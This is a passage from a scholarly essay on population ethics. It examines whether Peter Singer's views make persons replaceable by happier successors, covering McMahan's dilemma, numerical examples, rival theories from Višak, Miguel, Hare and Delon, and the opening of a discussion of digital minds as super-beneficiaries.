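Singer rejected the view that an empty universe is the best kind. To explain why the Peopled Universe is better, he introduced a second kind of value in the third edition of *Practical Ethics*. The first kind, *preference-dependent value*, is tied to what particular beings want, and the debit model still applies to it. The second, *preference-independent value*, is impersonal and makes a universe better whether or not anyone wants that value to exist.

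Singer left open whether only pleasure has value that does not depend on preferences, as the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought, or whether friendship, knowledge and other goods have it too. Any of these goods would serve his purpose, because each gives us a reason to want people to exist.

### What the second value was for

Singer wanted his view to permit births without implying that persons are replaceable. If happiness has value that does not depend on preferences, a child's happiness can make up for the small debit she leaves, but the debits left by killing a person remain.

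Singer also wanted an objection to what he calls Party & Go, a policy under which the people now alive enjoy themselves and leave no descendants. The debit model favours this policy, but if some value does not depend on preferences, the loss of all the good lives that would have followed can count against it.

However, the second value weakens Singer's original case for the debit model. His main evidence was that the model made having a happy child neutral, as most people think it is. If the child's happiness counts, having her is good, and a couple who would rather go hiking need a reason not to have her. Singer would have to accept that there is some reason to have her, though he could say it is weak.

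Some commentators doubted that Singer was entitled to the second value. Jan Narveson, who bases morality on agreements between people who can reciprocate, denied that any value is independent of preferences. He thought that someone who would rather have an empty universe merely has odd tastes and is entitled to them. In King and Singer, Singer replied that being entitled to an opinion does not make it true. But he said that whether there are moral facts that such a person gets wrong was too big a question for the occasion, and referred readers to Parfit. Frey complained that Singer had combined two theories of value without arguing that they were consistent. Sztybel was more sympathetic, asking why a theorist should ignore a real kind of value for the sake of a simpler model.

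Sztybel is right that simplicity alone is a poor reason to leave something out. But if a theory has only one value, we don't have to work out how much of one value is worth how much of another, and Singer admitted he was giving up this practical advantage. When two values clash, he wrote, "it isn't easy to see how we are to proceed." Killing a person to make room for happy successors is such a clash, so he left open the question that the debit model was supposed to answer.

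Singer defended the combination modestly. No theory about decisions that affect who will exist has satisfied most philosophers, and he thought an awkward result did not refute a theory if rival theories had worse results.

### The Happy Sheep Universe

Since Singer was now willing to count happiness for its own sake, he could have dropped preferences altogether. His Happy Sheep Universe shows one problem with doing so. A hedonist who compares the contented sheep with the people must prefer the universe with the greater surplus of pleasure. Singer does not say how many sheep there are, but if there are enough, the hedonist must prefer their universe, unless the hedonist follows John Stuart Mill in ranking some human pleasures above anything a sheep can feel.

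The two-value theory does not remove this difficulty. Friendship and knowledge can now add to the value of a person's life, as pleasure does, but frustrated ambitions still subtract from it, and sheep have hardly any of those. Suppose that after these subtractions each person's life scores +300 and each sheep's life +5 (invented figures, like the others in this section). A universe of sheep is then better than a universe of people if the sheep outnumber the people by more than sixty to one. To avoid this conclusion, Singer would have to give some preference-independent goods, such as human friendship, lexical priority over others, such as grazing, meaning that no amount of the lower good could outweigh any amount of the higher.

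### McMahan's dilemma

Lexical priority is also central to McMahan's objection, which is that no ranking of the two values gives Singer both of the results he wanted. The argument goes as follows:

1. Every person who is born will have some unsatisfied preferences, and on the debit model her satisfied ones do not make up for them.
2. Effects on other people aside, it is therefore permissible to create a person only if the preference-independent value in her life can outweigh her frustrated preferences.
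3. Preference-dependent value either has lexical priority over preference-independent value or does not.
4. If it does, no amount of happiness can outweigh a single frustrated wish, so it is wrong to create anyone.
5. If it does not, enough preference-independent value can outweigh the frustration of one person's wish to go on living.
6. Creating enough happy people would produce that much value.
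7. So either it is wrong to create anyone, or persons are replaceable, if not one for one then many for one.

Singer had already rejected lexical priority when he agreed with Francis that credits can outweigh debits. McMahan notes that the result is especially awkward for a view that treats animals as replaceable. If creating an animal produces enough independent value to make up for killing one, creating a person should produce more, because persons' lives usually contain much more happiness.

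Singer could compromise on the fourth step by giving lexical priority only to the wish to go on living, and letting happiness outweigh lesser disappointments. But it would still be wrong to create anyone except the few who will die feeling that they have lived long enough. Most people would like more time when they die, so nearly every birth eventually leads to a frustrated wish to live, and on this view no amount of happiness could outweigh that.

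The fifth and sixth steps are less secure than they look. The argument assumes that happy lives will add up to whatever total is needed, which denying lexical priority does not by itself guarantee. It also assumes that frustration counts equally whether we cause it by killing someone or by creating someone. Singer might reject either assumption, but the argument is easier to assess if we grant both.

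### Seven successors

Suppose that one unit of frustration cancels out 20 units of preference-independent value. A new life contains 500 units of such value and 10 units of frustration. The frustration cancels out 200 units of value, so the life has a net value of +300, and having the child is permissible.

If Ada lives, she has 300 units of preference-independent value ahead of her. Killing her removes that value and, on her original figures, also adds 85 units of frustration. At the same rate, the frustration counts as a loss of 1,700, so the total loss is 2,000. Replacing her with six successors adds 1,800, which is not enough to make up for this, but replacing her with seven adds 2,100 and makes the outcome better.

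The seven don't all have to be born at once. If Ada would have no descendants, one successor who founded a family of seven could be enough.

Raising the rate protects Ada better but makes each new life worth less:

| Units of independent value that offset one unit of frustration | Score of a new life | Loss from killing Ada | Successors needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +490 | 385 | 1 |
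| 10 | +400 | 1,150 | 3 |
| 20 | +300 | 2,000 | 7 |
| 40 | +100 | 3,700 | 37 |
| 49 | +10 | 4,465 | 447 |
| 50 | 0 | 4,550 | no number |
| 60 | −100 | 5,400 | no number |

If the rate is *r*, a new life scores 500 − 10*r* and killing Ada lowers the total by 300 + 85*r*. The number of successors needed is (300 + 85*r*) / (500 − 10*r*), rounded up. This number is finite as long as a new life has a positive score, but it grows without limit as *r* approaches 50. At exactly 50, births are neutral, so no number of successors can make up for killing her, and above 50, births are wrong.

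The neutral point permits births and keeps Ada safe, but it is neutral only for children with exactly these prospects. A child with 510 units of independent value and the same frustrations would score +10 at a rate of 50, and 455 such children would make up for killing Ada. Even at a rate of 60, which rules out ordinary births, a child with 1,000 units would score +400, and fourteen such children would make up for killing her.

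At high rates, sheep could also replace persons. A sheep whose life contains 5 units of pleasure and no frustrated wishes scores +5 at any rate. At a rate of 60, which would make it wrong to have ordinary children, 1,080 such sheep would make up for killing Ada. Only lexical priority would therefore make persons irreplaceable, since a finite rate would not do so even if it were high enough to make every human birth wrong.

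### If happy lives stop adding up

Singer might reject the sixth step of McMahan's argument by denying that each new happy life adds as much value as the last. He came close to this in King and Singer, when he answered Francis's worry that recognising intrinsic value in people's lives would mean we should keep increasing the population. He replied that this depends on what has intrinsic value. If the most valuable thing is the experience of solitude in a vast wilderness, for example, a larger population might be worse.

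This answers Francis, but a good that crowds destroy would not help Singer with McMahan's dilemma. In a crowded world, new people would reduce that good, so it could not make their births permissible. Singer needs a good that new lives increase, up to a point.

The simplest version is a cap. Suppose that each new life adds 500 units until the cap is reached, and that later lives add nothing. The cap does not limit frustration, so every later birth scores −200 and is wrong. If there is room under the cap for six lives at full value, new lives add at most 1,800 units net, which is too little to justify replacing Ada. If there is room for eight, they add up to 2,400, which is enough. A cap therefore protects Ada only if humanity ought to stop after another six or seven births.

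A gradual decline works better. Suppose the first new life scores +300 and each later one scores 80% as much as the one before. No score falls to zero, so every birth is permissible, but all the births together can never add more than 1,500, so no number of successors makes up for the 2,000 lost by killing Ada. McMahan's conclusion therefore strictly follows only if the value of happy lives adds up without limit.

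The gradual decline is hard to believe, though. On these figures, the twentieth child adds only about 4 units, although she is as happy as the first. Her frustrated preferences still subtract 200, so her 500 units of happiness must count as only about 204. For later children, that figure has to sink towards exactly 200, because births would be wrong if it fell below 200, and enough births would make up for the killing if it levelled off any higher. Nothing about happiness explains why its value should settle at exactly the amount that a child's frustrated preferences subtract.

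Singer would also lose his objection to Party & Go if the total value that future lives can add were limited. If that limit is 1,500 units, and each unit of preference strength counts for 20, then preferences for the policy with a total strength of more than 75 would outweigh all future lives. Billions of people who each wanted the party only slightly would exceed that total.

### If killing weighs more than creating

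Singer could instead say that thwarting a wish someone already has is worse than creating someone whose wish will go unsatisfied. Each unit of frustration might still subtract 20 in a new life, but subtract 200 when killing causes it. A birth then still adds 300, but killing Ada subtracts 17,300, so replacing her takes 58 successors. If each unit of frustration caused by killing subtracts 2,000, replacing her takes 568. As long as the extra weight is finite, some number of successors will be enough.

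Giving lexical priority only to existing people's preferences would avoid both halves of the dilemma. Births would be permissible unless they thwarted an existing person's preference, and no number of successors could make up for killing Ada. But the mildest wish of anyone now alive would outrank all the happiness of future generations. Singer stipulated that Business As Usual is slightly better for people now living. If they therefore prefer it, as most presumably would, this version of the theory would require the policy he wanted to condemn. He could limit the priority to cases of killing, but that would forbid a kind of action whatever its results, which a utilitarian cannot do at the fundamental level.

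McMahan argues that giving any extra weight to existing preferences conflicts with Singer's use of Parfit. Suppose we can either give an existing person a benefit she wants or ensure that a different child is born whose life will be better by the same amount. Parfit thought we have equally strong reasons to do either, but on Singer's combined view the existing person's desire makes the reason to benefit her stronger. The conflict is real, but it does not affect Singer's example of the two women. The fetus whose mother refuses the pill does not yet want to be cured, so neither woman thwarts an existing preference.

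### McMahan's repaired version

In the same article, McMahan suggests a combination of views that would have served Singer better. It drops the debit model and treats satisfying a preference as a positive good, but one that gives us a reason to act only if the preference already exists or will exist whatever we choose. Happiness and other goods that don't depend on preferences count impersonally, including in people we create. Preference-based reasons take priority over these impersonal reasons, though not lexical priority.

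On this version, a child's future preferences count neither for nor against creating her, so the new life in the example scores its full 500 units. This version does not imply that ordinary births are wrong, and the suffering in a miserable life still gives us an impersonal reason not to create it.

For Ada, only the preferences she has now count. If she lives, she satisfies 90 of them and not the other 10, which scores +80. If someone kills her, she scores −100. The difference is 180, which at a rate of 20 is a loss of 3,600. Adding her 300 units of remaining happiness brings the loss to 3,900, and eight successors make up for it.

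Requiring eight successors is hardly better than requiring seven. The advantage appears at higher rates, because raising the rate no longer makes births worse. At a rate of 1,000, killing Ada loses 180,300 in value, and replacing her takes 361 successors, each of whom still scores +500. McMahan can therefore give preferences as much weight as he likes without implying that it is wrong to have children. He concludes that the conditions under which this theory would permit killing a person to create better-off people are unlikely to arise.

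McMahan's repaired version resembles the mixture of the total and prior existence views that, as Persson recounts, Singer dropped in the second edition. But McMahan distinguishes two kinds of reason, whereas Singer's mixture distinguished persons from merely conscious beings. Singer's early suggestion gave no weight to the happiness of a possible successor who would be a person, but McMahan's version counts it, which is why persons remain replaceable in principle.

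McMahan says that if the theory is purely utilitarian, it must permit killing an innocent person who strongly wants to live, provided that this allows enough well-off individuals to exist. Those individuals could even be animals. If the rate is 20, it would take 780 of the happy sheep to make up for killing Ada.

The repaired version also has trouble with a child who will be happy only because others deceive her. Suppose she will devote her life to work that, unknown to her, comes to nothing, have friends who only pretend to like her, and die content. If the impersonal good is happiness, the repaired version finds nothing wrong with creating her, because her frustrated preferences do not count in that decision and she never suffers from them. The debit model does count them. A longer list of impersonal goods would help, since it could include real friendship, but it would count only the lack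 of friendship and not her desire for it.

### Singer's move to hedonistic utilitarianism

Singer did not adopt a repaired version. When he and de Lazari-Radek began work on *The Point of View of the Universe*, he still considered himself a preference utilitarian, though with doubts. De Lazari-Radek drew on Sidgwick to criticise that view, and she had an answer to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people whatever experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. In the interview *Twenty Questions*, Singer called her arguments the "final push" that made him a hedonistic utilitarian.

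Singer's view of ethics itself was also changing. He had followed Hare in deriving preference utilitarianism from the idea that moral judgements are prescriptions we are willing to apply universally. By 2014 he believed in objective moral truths instead. In the preface to the third edition, which Magill's *Practical Ethics by Peter Singer* quotes, he was between the two views, "more ready to entertain – although not yet embrace" such truths. Preference-independent value fits the later view much better than Hare's, so his adding it in 2011 looks like an early sign of the change.

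Hedonism removes the problem of trading off two values, and the special protection that future-directed preferences gave to persons. In a passage Zuolo quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer write that for a hedonist the difference between self-aware beings and others "is not intrinsically significant". Self-aware beings may be capable of greater pleasure, but presumably also of greater misery. The remaining reasons for treating the killing of persons as worse are indirect, such as other people's fear. Zuolo concludes that the book endorses replaceability even more clearly than before.

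McMahan finds the book's three or so pages on replacement inconclusive. He argues that the change of theory does not affect what Singer can consistently say about replacing persons, because that depends on whose good counts, not on whether the good is pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences.

McMahan is right that this settles whether persons are replaceable, but hedonism changes how easily they can be replaced. Ada's frustrated plans now count only for any happiness they would have brought her. Killing her loses 300 units, and a single successor who has 500 outweighs that loss.

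In the interview, Singer said that he leaned towards the total view but was still unsure about it. He accepted that it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. On the total view, Ada's successors would not even need to live well to outweigh her remaining 300 units of happiness, since 301 successors with one unit each over a lifetime would be enough. So would 61 happy sheep. Singer could not use Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures to avoid this result, because he also said that he rejected that distinction.

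Singer has also sounded unsure about animals. He told the interviewers that he took seriously Tatjana Višak's criticism, in *Killing Happy Animals*, that he was too permissive about killing contented animals and replacing them. Allegri (2024), in *Singer and the New Animal Liberation*, traces three positions that Singer has moved between. The first is that the lives of merely conscious beings have no direct value. The second is that death harms such beings, but less than it harms persons. The third is that death harms them, but a new animal's good life can compensate. Allegri argues that *Animal Liberation Now* (2023) still contains traces of the first, because Singer writes there that being able to feel pain does not give a being a right to life.

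In his 2025 foreword, Singer accepted McMahan's criticism of the 2011 combination and apologised for its awkwardness. His excuse was that he had begun to doubt preference utilitarianism at about the time his contract required him to deliver the new edition. He wrote that ten years earlier he would have been happy to answer his critics in detail and say where he needed to think again, but at 79 he had other uses for his time and no longer held the view McMahan was criticising.

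## Other grounds for holding that persons are irreplaceable

Singer's move to hedonism left him with no reason in principle to treat persons as irreplaceable. Other philosophers have offered reasons that do not depend on the debit model, and Singer offered one while he was still a preference utilitarian.

### Life as a journey

Singer used Shakespeare's phrase "life's uncertain voyage" as the title of a 1987 essay in honour of the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, and returned to it in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*. In his example of the trek to Nepal, he will be only slightly disappointed if the government bans tourism while he is still daydreaming about going. He will mind far more if he has already bought a non-refundable ticket, or has walked a long way towards his destination, Thyangboche Monastery at the foot of Mount Everest.

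He thinks ending a life is similar. A couple who decide not to have a child prevent a journey that no traveller has planned, which is not seriously wrong. As people set goals and work towards them, it becomes worse to end their lives. It may become less bad towards the end of life, when they have either done most of what they could have done or are unlikely to do it. The comparison also explains why it is wrong to conceive a miserable child, whose journey is bound to fail, and why Parfit's two women both act wrongly, since each sends out a traveller with worse prospects than one she could have sent instead.

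The journey model takes account of the effort people have put into their goals, which the debit model leaves out. Two people may want equally strongly to be surgeons, but if one has trained for ten years and the other has only applied, the first seems to lose more by dying. However, this consideration gives less protection to people who have invested less. An heir who has drifted pleasantly to the age of forty has invested very little, yet few people would think it less wrong to kill him. Singer can reply that hopes and desires count as well as time and effort, but in the heir's case this just repeats the earlier argument from preferences.

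The idea that killing becomes less bad late in life is also doubtful. Zuolo quotes a remark from the 1987 essay that we do not generally think doctors should make the same efforts to keep seriously ill people alive whatever their age. That may be true when a hospital has one bed for two patients and must turn one away, but it hardly shows that murdering an eighty-year-old woman is less wrong than murdering a thirty-year-old woman.

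In the standard replacement case, the killer breaks off Ada's journey at forty and a successor sets out on a better one. Whether the better journey can outweigh the broken one depends on what a completed journey is worth. Suppose that breaking off Ada's journey counts as a loss of 500 and each completed journey adds 60. One successor then doesn't make up for the killing, but nine do. If a completed journey adds nothing, no number of successors is enough. But then there is no reason to start any journey for the traveller's sake, and nearly every birth makes things worse, because few people reach everything they set out for. Singer therefore faces the same choice between credits and debits when he treats lives as journeys.

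Singer wrote, correctly, that his picture does not require us to regard people as replaceable once their journey has properly begun, but it does not rule this out either. It may even make Ada easier to replace, because many trekkers care about the walking as much as reaching the monastery. If the walking matters, the years Ada has already lived are not wasted when she dies, and her successor can do more walking than she would have done.

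Someone may still find the picture of life as a journey convincing for a different reason. If a guide turns back one trekker at the last bridge so that a hundred others can set out from Kathmandu, he seems to wrong her, however much the hundred enjoy themselves. But this is a claim about what we may do to a traveller, not about how much good the journeys contain, and Singer's utilitarianism does not include such claims at the fundamental level.

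### Leaving possible people out of the sum

The prior existence view doesn't count the good of Ada's successors at all, so no number of them can outweigh her. McMahan thinks this is the only form of utilitarianism that can avoid making persons replaceable. It protects pigs from replacement just as firmly, which Singer saw as a drawback but Tatjana Višak sees as an attraction.

In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), Višak used this result to challenge the common assumption that utilitarianism as such allows farmers to kill contented animals and replace them. She returned to the subject in a 2015 collection she edited with Robert Garner. In *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a review of that collection, Sebo reports that Višak now defended a "saturating-counterpart person-affecting utilitarianism".

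Theories of this kind judge outcomes by how well they go for particular individuals, but let one individual stand in for another. They pair those who would exist in only one outcome with those who would exist only in the other, as far as the numbers allow. This helps with the second of Parfit's two women, because her child is paired with the healthy child she could have had and is the worse off of the two. In the standard replacement case, however, Ada exists in both outcomes, so they compare her with herself. That leaves nobody to pair with the successor, whose happiness therefore does not count as a gain.

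Pairing gives up some of the protection that the plain prior existence view provides. Suppose that killing Ada would change which thousand children are born over the next century, but not how many, and that each child would be 1 unit happier than the one who would otherwise have been born in its place. On the plain view, these children do not count. On a theory that pairs them, there is a gain of 1,000 units, which is more than the 300 units of happiness Ada would lose. The children are not successors in the strict sense, because someone would have been born in each place anyway, but Ada would still die for the sake of people who would not otherwise have existed.

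Nils Holtug criticised Višak's approach in the same collection. In *On the value of coming into existence*, Holtug (2001) had already argued that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. He even thinks that, in an important sense, a person can be harmed by not coming into existence. Delon reports that Višak, like some others, assumes that beings who never exist have no welfare, so there is nothing to compare an existing being's life with. If Holtug is right, the successor benefits from Ada's death, and Višak needs some other reason for not counting this benefit.

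Hare made a similar point. He wrote that happy people are glad to exist, so they presumably compare existing with not existing. He said he would prefer the life of a trout on a small English fish farm to the life of almost any wild fish, and to no life at all. Delon answers that such a preference may count just as much against killing the trout. If the trout is glad to be alive, it would presumably also be glad to stay alive, and learning that the farmer bred it for slaughter would give it no reason to change its mind.

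In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist takes a position between Višak's and Holtug's. He thinks we can create people whose lives contain things that are good or bad for them, but we cannot make them better off than if we had never created them, because nothing has any value, not even zero, for someone who does not exist.

Bykvist's view shows why the miserable child is a difficult case for Višak's side. If an act can wrong someone only by making her worse off than she would have been, parents do not wrong a child by conceiving one whose life will be full of pain. If the pain counts without that comparison, it gives them a reason not to conceive the child, but then the successor's happiness seems to give someone a reason to create her. So deciding whether existence can be compared with non-existence would not by itself decide whether persons are replaceable. Delon treats it as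 an open question whether a benefit of the kind Bykvist describes could make up for a death.

A defender of the prior existence view could deal with the miserable child by counting a new life only if it would be bad on the whole. Having a miserable child would then be wrong, having a happy one would be neutral, and no number of happy successors could make up for killing Ada. Unlike the ledger, this rule would not condemn ordinary births, because it judges each life as a whole instead of adding up its disappointments. It seems to be the best version of the view for protecting Ada from large numbers of successors. But it restates the common belief about having children without explaining it, and like the unmodified view, it protects Ada only until the successors exist.

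Shelly Kagan, another contributor to Višak and Garner's collection, thinks that utilitarians should accept the total view. Sebo reports that Kagan finds it more plausible than its rivals, although he grants that "replaceability for mere animals does seem to follow", where "mere animals" are those with no interests in their own future. He adds that preference utilitarians can accept replaceability for these animals without accepting it for persons.

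That last claim holds only if they score preferences differently from pleasures; otherwise Hart's objection applies again. But if they count preferences only as debits and pleasures in both directions, their theory is much like the one in Singer's third edition, and McMahan's dilemma applies to it. Zuolo refers readers to Kagan for an analysis of the ambiguity in that edition, which mixes an argument from preferences with a hedonistic one.

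### Whether the successor's life results from the killing

In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Miguel tries to block replacement without giving up hedonism or the total view. He points out that killing a pig does not by itself produce another, because the farmer also has to breed the new one and look after it. He therefore proposes that when several actions together produce a result, that result is not a consequence of any one of them. Since utilitarians judge an action by its consequences, the new pig's happiness cannot justify the killing.

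He illustrates the need for such a link with a lynx that escaped from a Welsh animal park and was shot dead in November 2017. Suppose another lynx had been born at the park just afterwards and had lived at least as well. Its life would not have justified the shooting, because that lynx would have been born anyway. On Miguel's proposal, successors are also irrelevant when their births depend on a killing, if someone must do something more to bring them about. He discusses only animals, but the same reasoning would protect Ada, however many successors there were.

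A critic might imagine a machine that kills Ada and raises her successor at the press of a button. Miguel answers that setting up the machine is a further action, so his restriction still applies. Another critic might ask whether the whole sequence of killing and creation is permissible. Miguel allows that some forms of utilitarianism could judge sequences, but he thinks they would have to explain how a good sequence relates to the acts within it, since one wrong act might spoil the rest. He also doubts that anyone can choose a sequence that includes other people's actions, but this doubt does not apply if one person plans and carries out everything.

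Miguel's restriction also excludes consequences that utilitarians want to count. A donation to a famine charity saves lives only if other people buy food and deliver it, so on his proposal the lives saved are not a consequence of the donation. Singer has spent much of his career urging people to make such donations, so he could hardly accept this result.

### Interests and the constraint against killing

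McMahan bases his own account on interests, which a being can have without wanting anything for its future. He thinks the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how strongly they are now psychologically connected to their future self at that time. Sebo calls this the Time-Relative Interest Account of the harm of death.

A conscious fetus has almost no such connections with its later self. It will have the same mind, in the sense that its consciousness will continue, but it has no memories, plans or character to carry forward. McMahan thinks that even this continuity of consciousness matters a little, and supports this with a thought experiment from Bernard Williams. You learn that over the next hour a process will erase all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits while your brain stays conscious, and that someone will then torture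 your body. It seems rational to fear the torture, although only the continuing consciousness connects you with the victim.

McMahan holds that the reason to satisfy an existing individual's interest in a benefit is stronger than the reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Ada has 300 units of good ahead of her, which her connections with her future self give a weight of 0.8, while a pig has 20 units ahead of it with a weight of only 0.1. Suppose too that satisfying an interest counts ten times as much as creating the same amount of good in a new life. The reason not to kill the pig then has a strength of 20 (20 × 0.1 × 10), which is less than the reason to create a new pig with 30 units of good in its life. The reason not to kill Ada has a strength of 2,400 (300 × 0.8 × 10), which is far greater than the reason to create a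 successor with 500 units.

This account yields Singer's contrast between the person and the pig without the ledger, and it handles several cases that are difficult for an argument from desires. David, who is depressed, still has a strong interest in his future even though he does not want it today, and so does the teenager who cares about very little yet. A sleeping infant has as much interest in living as one who is awake. Using a drug to erase Ada's wish to live also does little to weaken the case against killing her. If the drug leaves her memory and character intact, she is still closely connected with her future self. If it erases these too, giving her the drug thwarts the strong interest she had just before she took it.

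But five successors with 500 units each would outweigh the reason not to kill Ada. A larger multiplier would only raise the number of successors needed. McMahan thinks that interests are enough to rule out almost any exchange of one person for a better-off successor, but he recognizes that the reason to create a very large number of people could still outweigh the reason not to kill. This is one of his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism.

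He therefore adds a *deontological constraint*, a rule that forbids certain acts even when they would have better results. This one forbids killing or harming people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. Because the constraint concerns what an agent does, not how much harm the outcome contains, it would forbid a surgeon to take Ada's heart for Bea even if Bea already exists and stands to lose more by dying. A killer therefore could not get round it by creating the successor first.

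McMahan does not think any constraint is absolute. It would be hard to insist that no one may kill an innocent person even to save a million others. He therefore accepts that replacing a person might be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, and says it is perhaps enough that doing so is never permissible in practice. Suppose the constraint no longer applies once an act would produce a million units of good. A little over 2,000 successors at 500 units each would reach that threshold, after subtracting Ada's loss.

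A defender of the constraint could do better by restricting what may override it. Killing one person might be justified to prevent a disaster for people who already exist, but never to create extra happy people. Ada would then be irreplaceable even in principle, though her protection would not be absolute. McMahan does not propose this. He thinks the good of creating people gives us a moral reason to act in other cases, so he would have to explain why it should count for nothing in this one. Still, many people draw a similar distinction when they would allow a government to kill one innocent person to stop a plague, but not to entertain a crowd, however large.

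McMahan applies the constraint only to beings with a certain moral status, which he bases on psychological capacities, and the constraint's strength varies with that status. Animals that are not self-conscious can therefore be replaceable, and so can some human beings. Many people believe that if a woman learns that her fetus has an incurable condition that would make the child's life short and of low quality, she has a moral reason to end the pregnancy and conceive again. McMahan argues that anyone who accepts this about a fetus late in pregnancy should, to be consistent, also accept it about a premature infant, who is younger and less developed than a fetus close to birth.

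Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, objects to accounts that give persons a special standing. He thinks any line between persons and other conscious beings is arbitrary, because mental capacities evolved gradually and come in degrees. McMahan can answer that his account needs no such line, because it treats status as a matter of degree. But human adults also differ in their mental capacities, and hardly anyone believes that the constraint against killing protects clever people more than others. If McMahan treats everyone above a certain level as equal, he needs a line after all, and Ebert can object to it. Ebert prefers to base the wrongness of killing on the capacity for conscious experience, which he thinks a being either has or lacks. He concludes that killing an animal is not normally easier to justify than killing a human being, so his account protects Ada but gives the pig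 the same protection.

### Fear, grief and firm rules

A utilitarian cannot adopt McMahan's constraint as a basic principle, but could treat it as a useful rule. Philosophers have long tried this. In *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights*, Pluhar (1990) examined several utilitarian answers to the objections about killing and replacement, including an attempt to fit genuine moral rights into the theory. She concluded that none of them worked, and that people who cannot accept what utilitarianism implies about killing and replacement must look for a different theory.

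In the passage on hedonism that Zuolo quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite the grief of those close to the victim and the fear of other people. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, had already held that the main reason against murder was the terror it spreads. The standard replacement case excludes both grief and fear.

Hare's everyday rules are meant to hold even then. He contrasted an "archangel", who can work out the best action in every case, with a "prole", who does best to follow rules without question. Most people are somewhere in between. They should absorb good rules so deeply that breaking one makes them feel guilty, and question the rules only "in a cool hour". Someone with a suitable upbringing would therefore refuse to kill Ada, and would not first calculate whether anyone would find out.

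Zuolo doubts that this is enough. In 2010, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended *esoteric morality*, the idea that an act may be right if it stays secret even though it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. Zuolo argues that they have not shown why such principles could not often override the everyday rule against killing. If they could, the theory would have no answer to the old problem of killing in secret.

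One reply is that real killers can hardly ever be sure of keeping their secret. Suppose that discovery would cause 100,000 units of fear and grief, and that the killer thinks there is a 1% chance of it, so the expected loss is 1,000 units. On Singer's later hedonism, killing Ada also loses her 300 units of happiness. One successor with 500 units would not make up for the total expected loss of 1,300, but three would, because they add 1,500. The reply therefore gives people a good reason not to replace one person with another, but the reason becomes weaker as the number of successors grows. Hare would also be most willing to set aside an everyday rule when the numbers are large, since he allowed that we might be justified in violating some people's rights to save many lives.

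The indirect reasons against killing can also weaken as the number of victims grows. The 2019 online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* was about a case in which someone kills everybody and replaces them with happier beings. If the killing is sudden and painless, nobody is left to grieve or be afraid. Carl Shulman, who is sympathetic to judging acts by their results but does not call himself a utilitarian, replied that such plans would probably defeat their own purpose in practice. Even if they would not, he thought that utilitarians should want to change their outlook and bind themselves in advance, so that they would not treat the rest of society so badly.

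Shulman's proposal is a better answer to Zuolo than the risk of discovery. People who have really bound themselves will not look for exceptions, and others can trust them, which has large benefits of its own. But the proposal justifies having a certain character. If someone with that character refuses to kill Ada in the standard replacement case, a utilitarian who judges each act by its results must still say that killing her would have had the better outcome.

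People may also be unable to keep the rule while believing the theory behind it. Williams objected that the everyday attitudes in Hare's theory work only if people do not see them as tools. Someone who refuses to kill because she finds other people's lives precious cannot easily regard that feeling as a device for raising total welfare. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics and the overall aim of victory at the same time. The philosopher Dale Miller added that such attitudes are resilient. We can step back from them only briefly, so we need not think in both ways at once.

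Delon, in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, uses Williams's objection against Gary Varner, who applied Hare's theory to animals. Varner reserves the term "person" for beings who can tell the story of their own lives, which he thinks requires language, and under his everyday rules persons have rights. He classes great apes, elephants and scrub jays as "near-persons" because they have some sense of themselves over time. He classes most farm animals as "merely sentient". Under his rules, people should respect these animals and not kill them unnecessarily, but humane farmers may kill and replace them.

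Delon doubts that ordinary people can combine respect with replaceability. He cites an experiment in which participants given dried beef attributed less of a mind and a lower moral status to cows than participants given nuts did. In another study, people attributed less sentience to tree kangaroos when the researchers classed the animals as food. Varner himself thinks people should not regard their pets as replaceable, because loving an animal rules this out. Delon sees no good reason to expect that a different attitude would work for farm animals.

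He accepts that Williams may have underestimated how well everyday attitudes survive reflection, and that some ranchers might care about their bison for the animals' own sake while sincerely believing that a painless death does not wrong them. He doubts that consumers who never meet the animals could hold both attitudes, but says he would welcome an argument that they could. Singer has suggested that a simple rule against killing animals for food may be the best way to encourage respect for them. Such a rule would avoid Delon's problem, but everyday morality would then protect the pig from replacement, as it protects Ada.

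The problem is less serious for persons, because nobody proposes an everyday rule that treats them as replaceable. A two-level utilitarian only has to accept, when reflecting calmly, that the world might be better if a happier person replaced her friend, and then go back to treating her friend as irreplaceable. Many people could probably manage this, much as a doctor can use statistics to help plan a hospital's budget and still do everything possible for the patient in front of her. The theory would then give her good reasons to treat her friend as irreplaceable without giving her any reason to believe it.

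## What the views imply if the successors are digital persons

Singer and his critics had human or animal successors in mind. These take months or years to produce and need food and land, which limits their number, and nobody can decide in advance what they will want. Neither limit necessarily applies to *digital minds*, computer systems with experiences and preferences of their own. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds are possible, but those discussed here mostly assume they are and ask what would follow. A self-aware digital mind would be a person in Singer's sense.

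In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers could one day build something similar. They call it a *super-beneficiary*, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

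Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a digital mind could get more well-being from the same resources than a human does. Anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind in moments. It would need no housing or medicine, and it might think thousands of times faster than a human, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might also enjoy more intense pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. Engineers would not have to copy that pattern. Some of these ways matter only on particular theories of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom think nearly every popular theory allows at least one.

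### Preferences made to order

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the way to produce it with the fewest resources is to build minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and one that wants someone to press a certain red button at least once.

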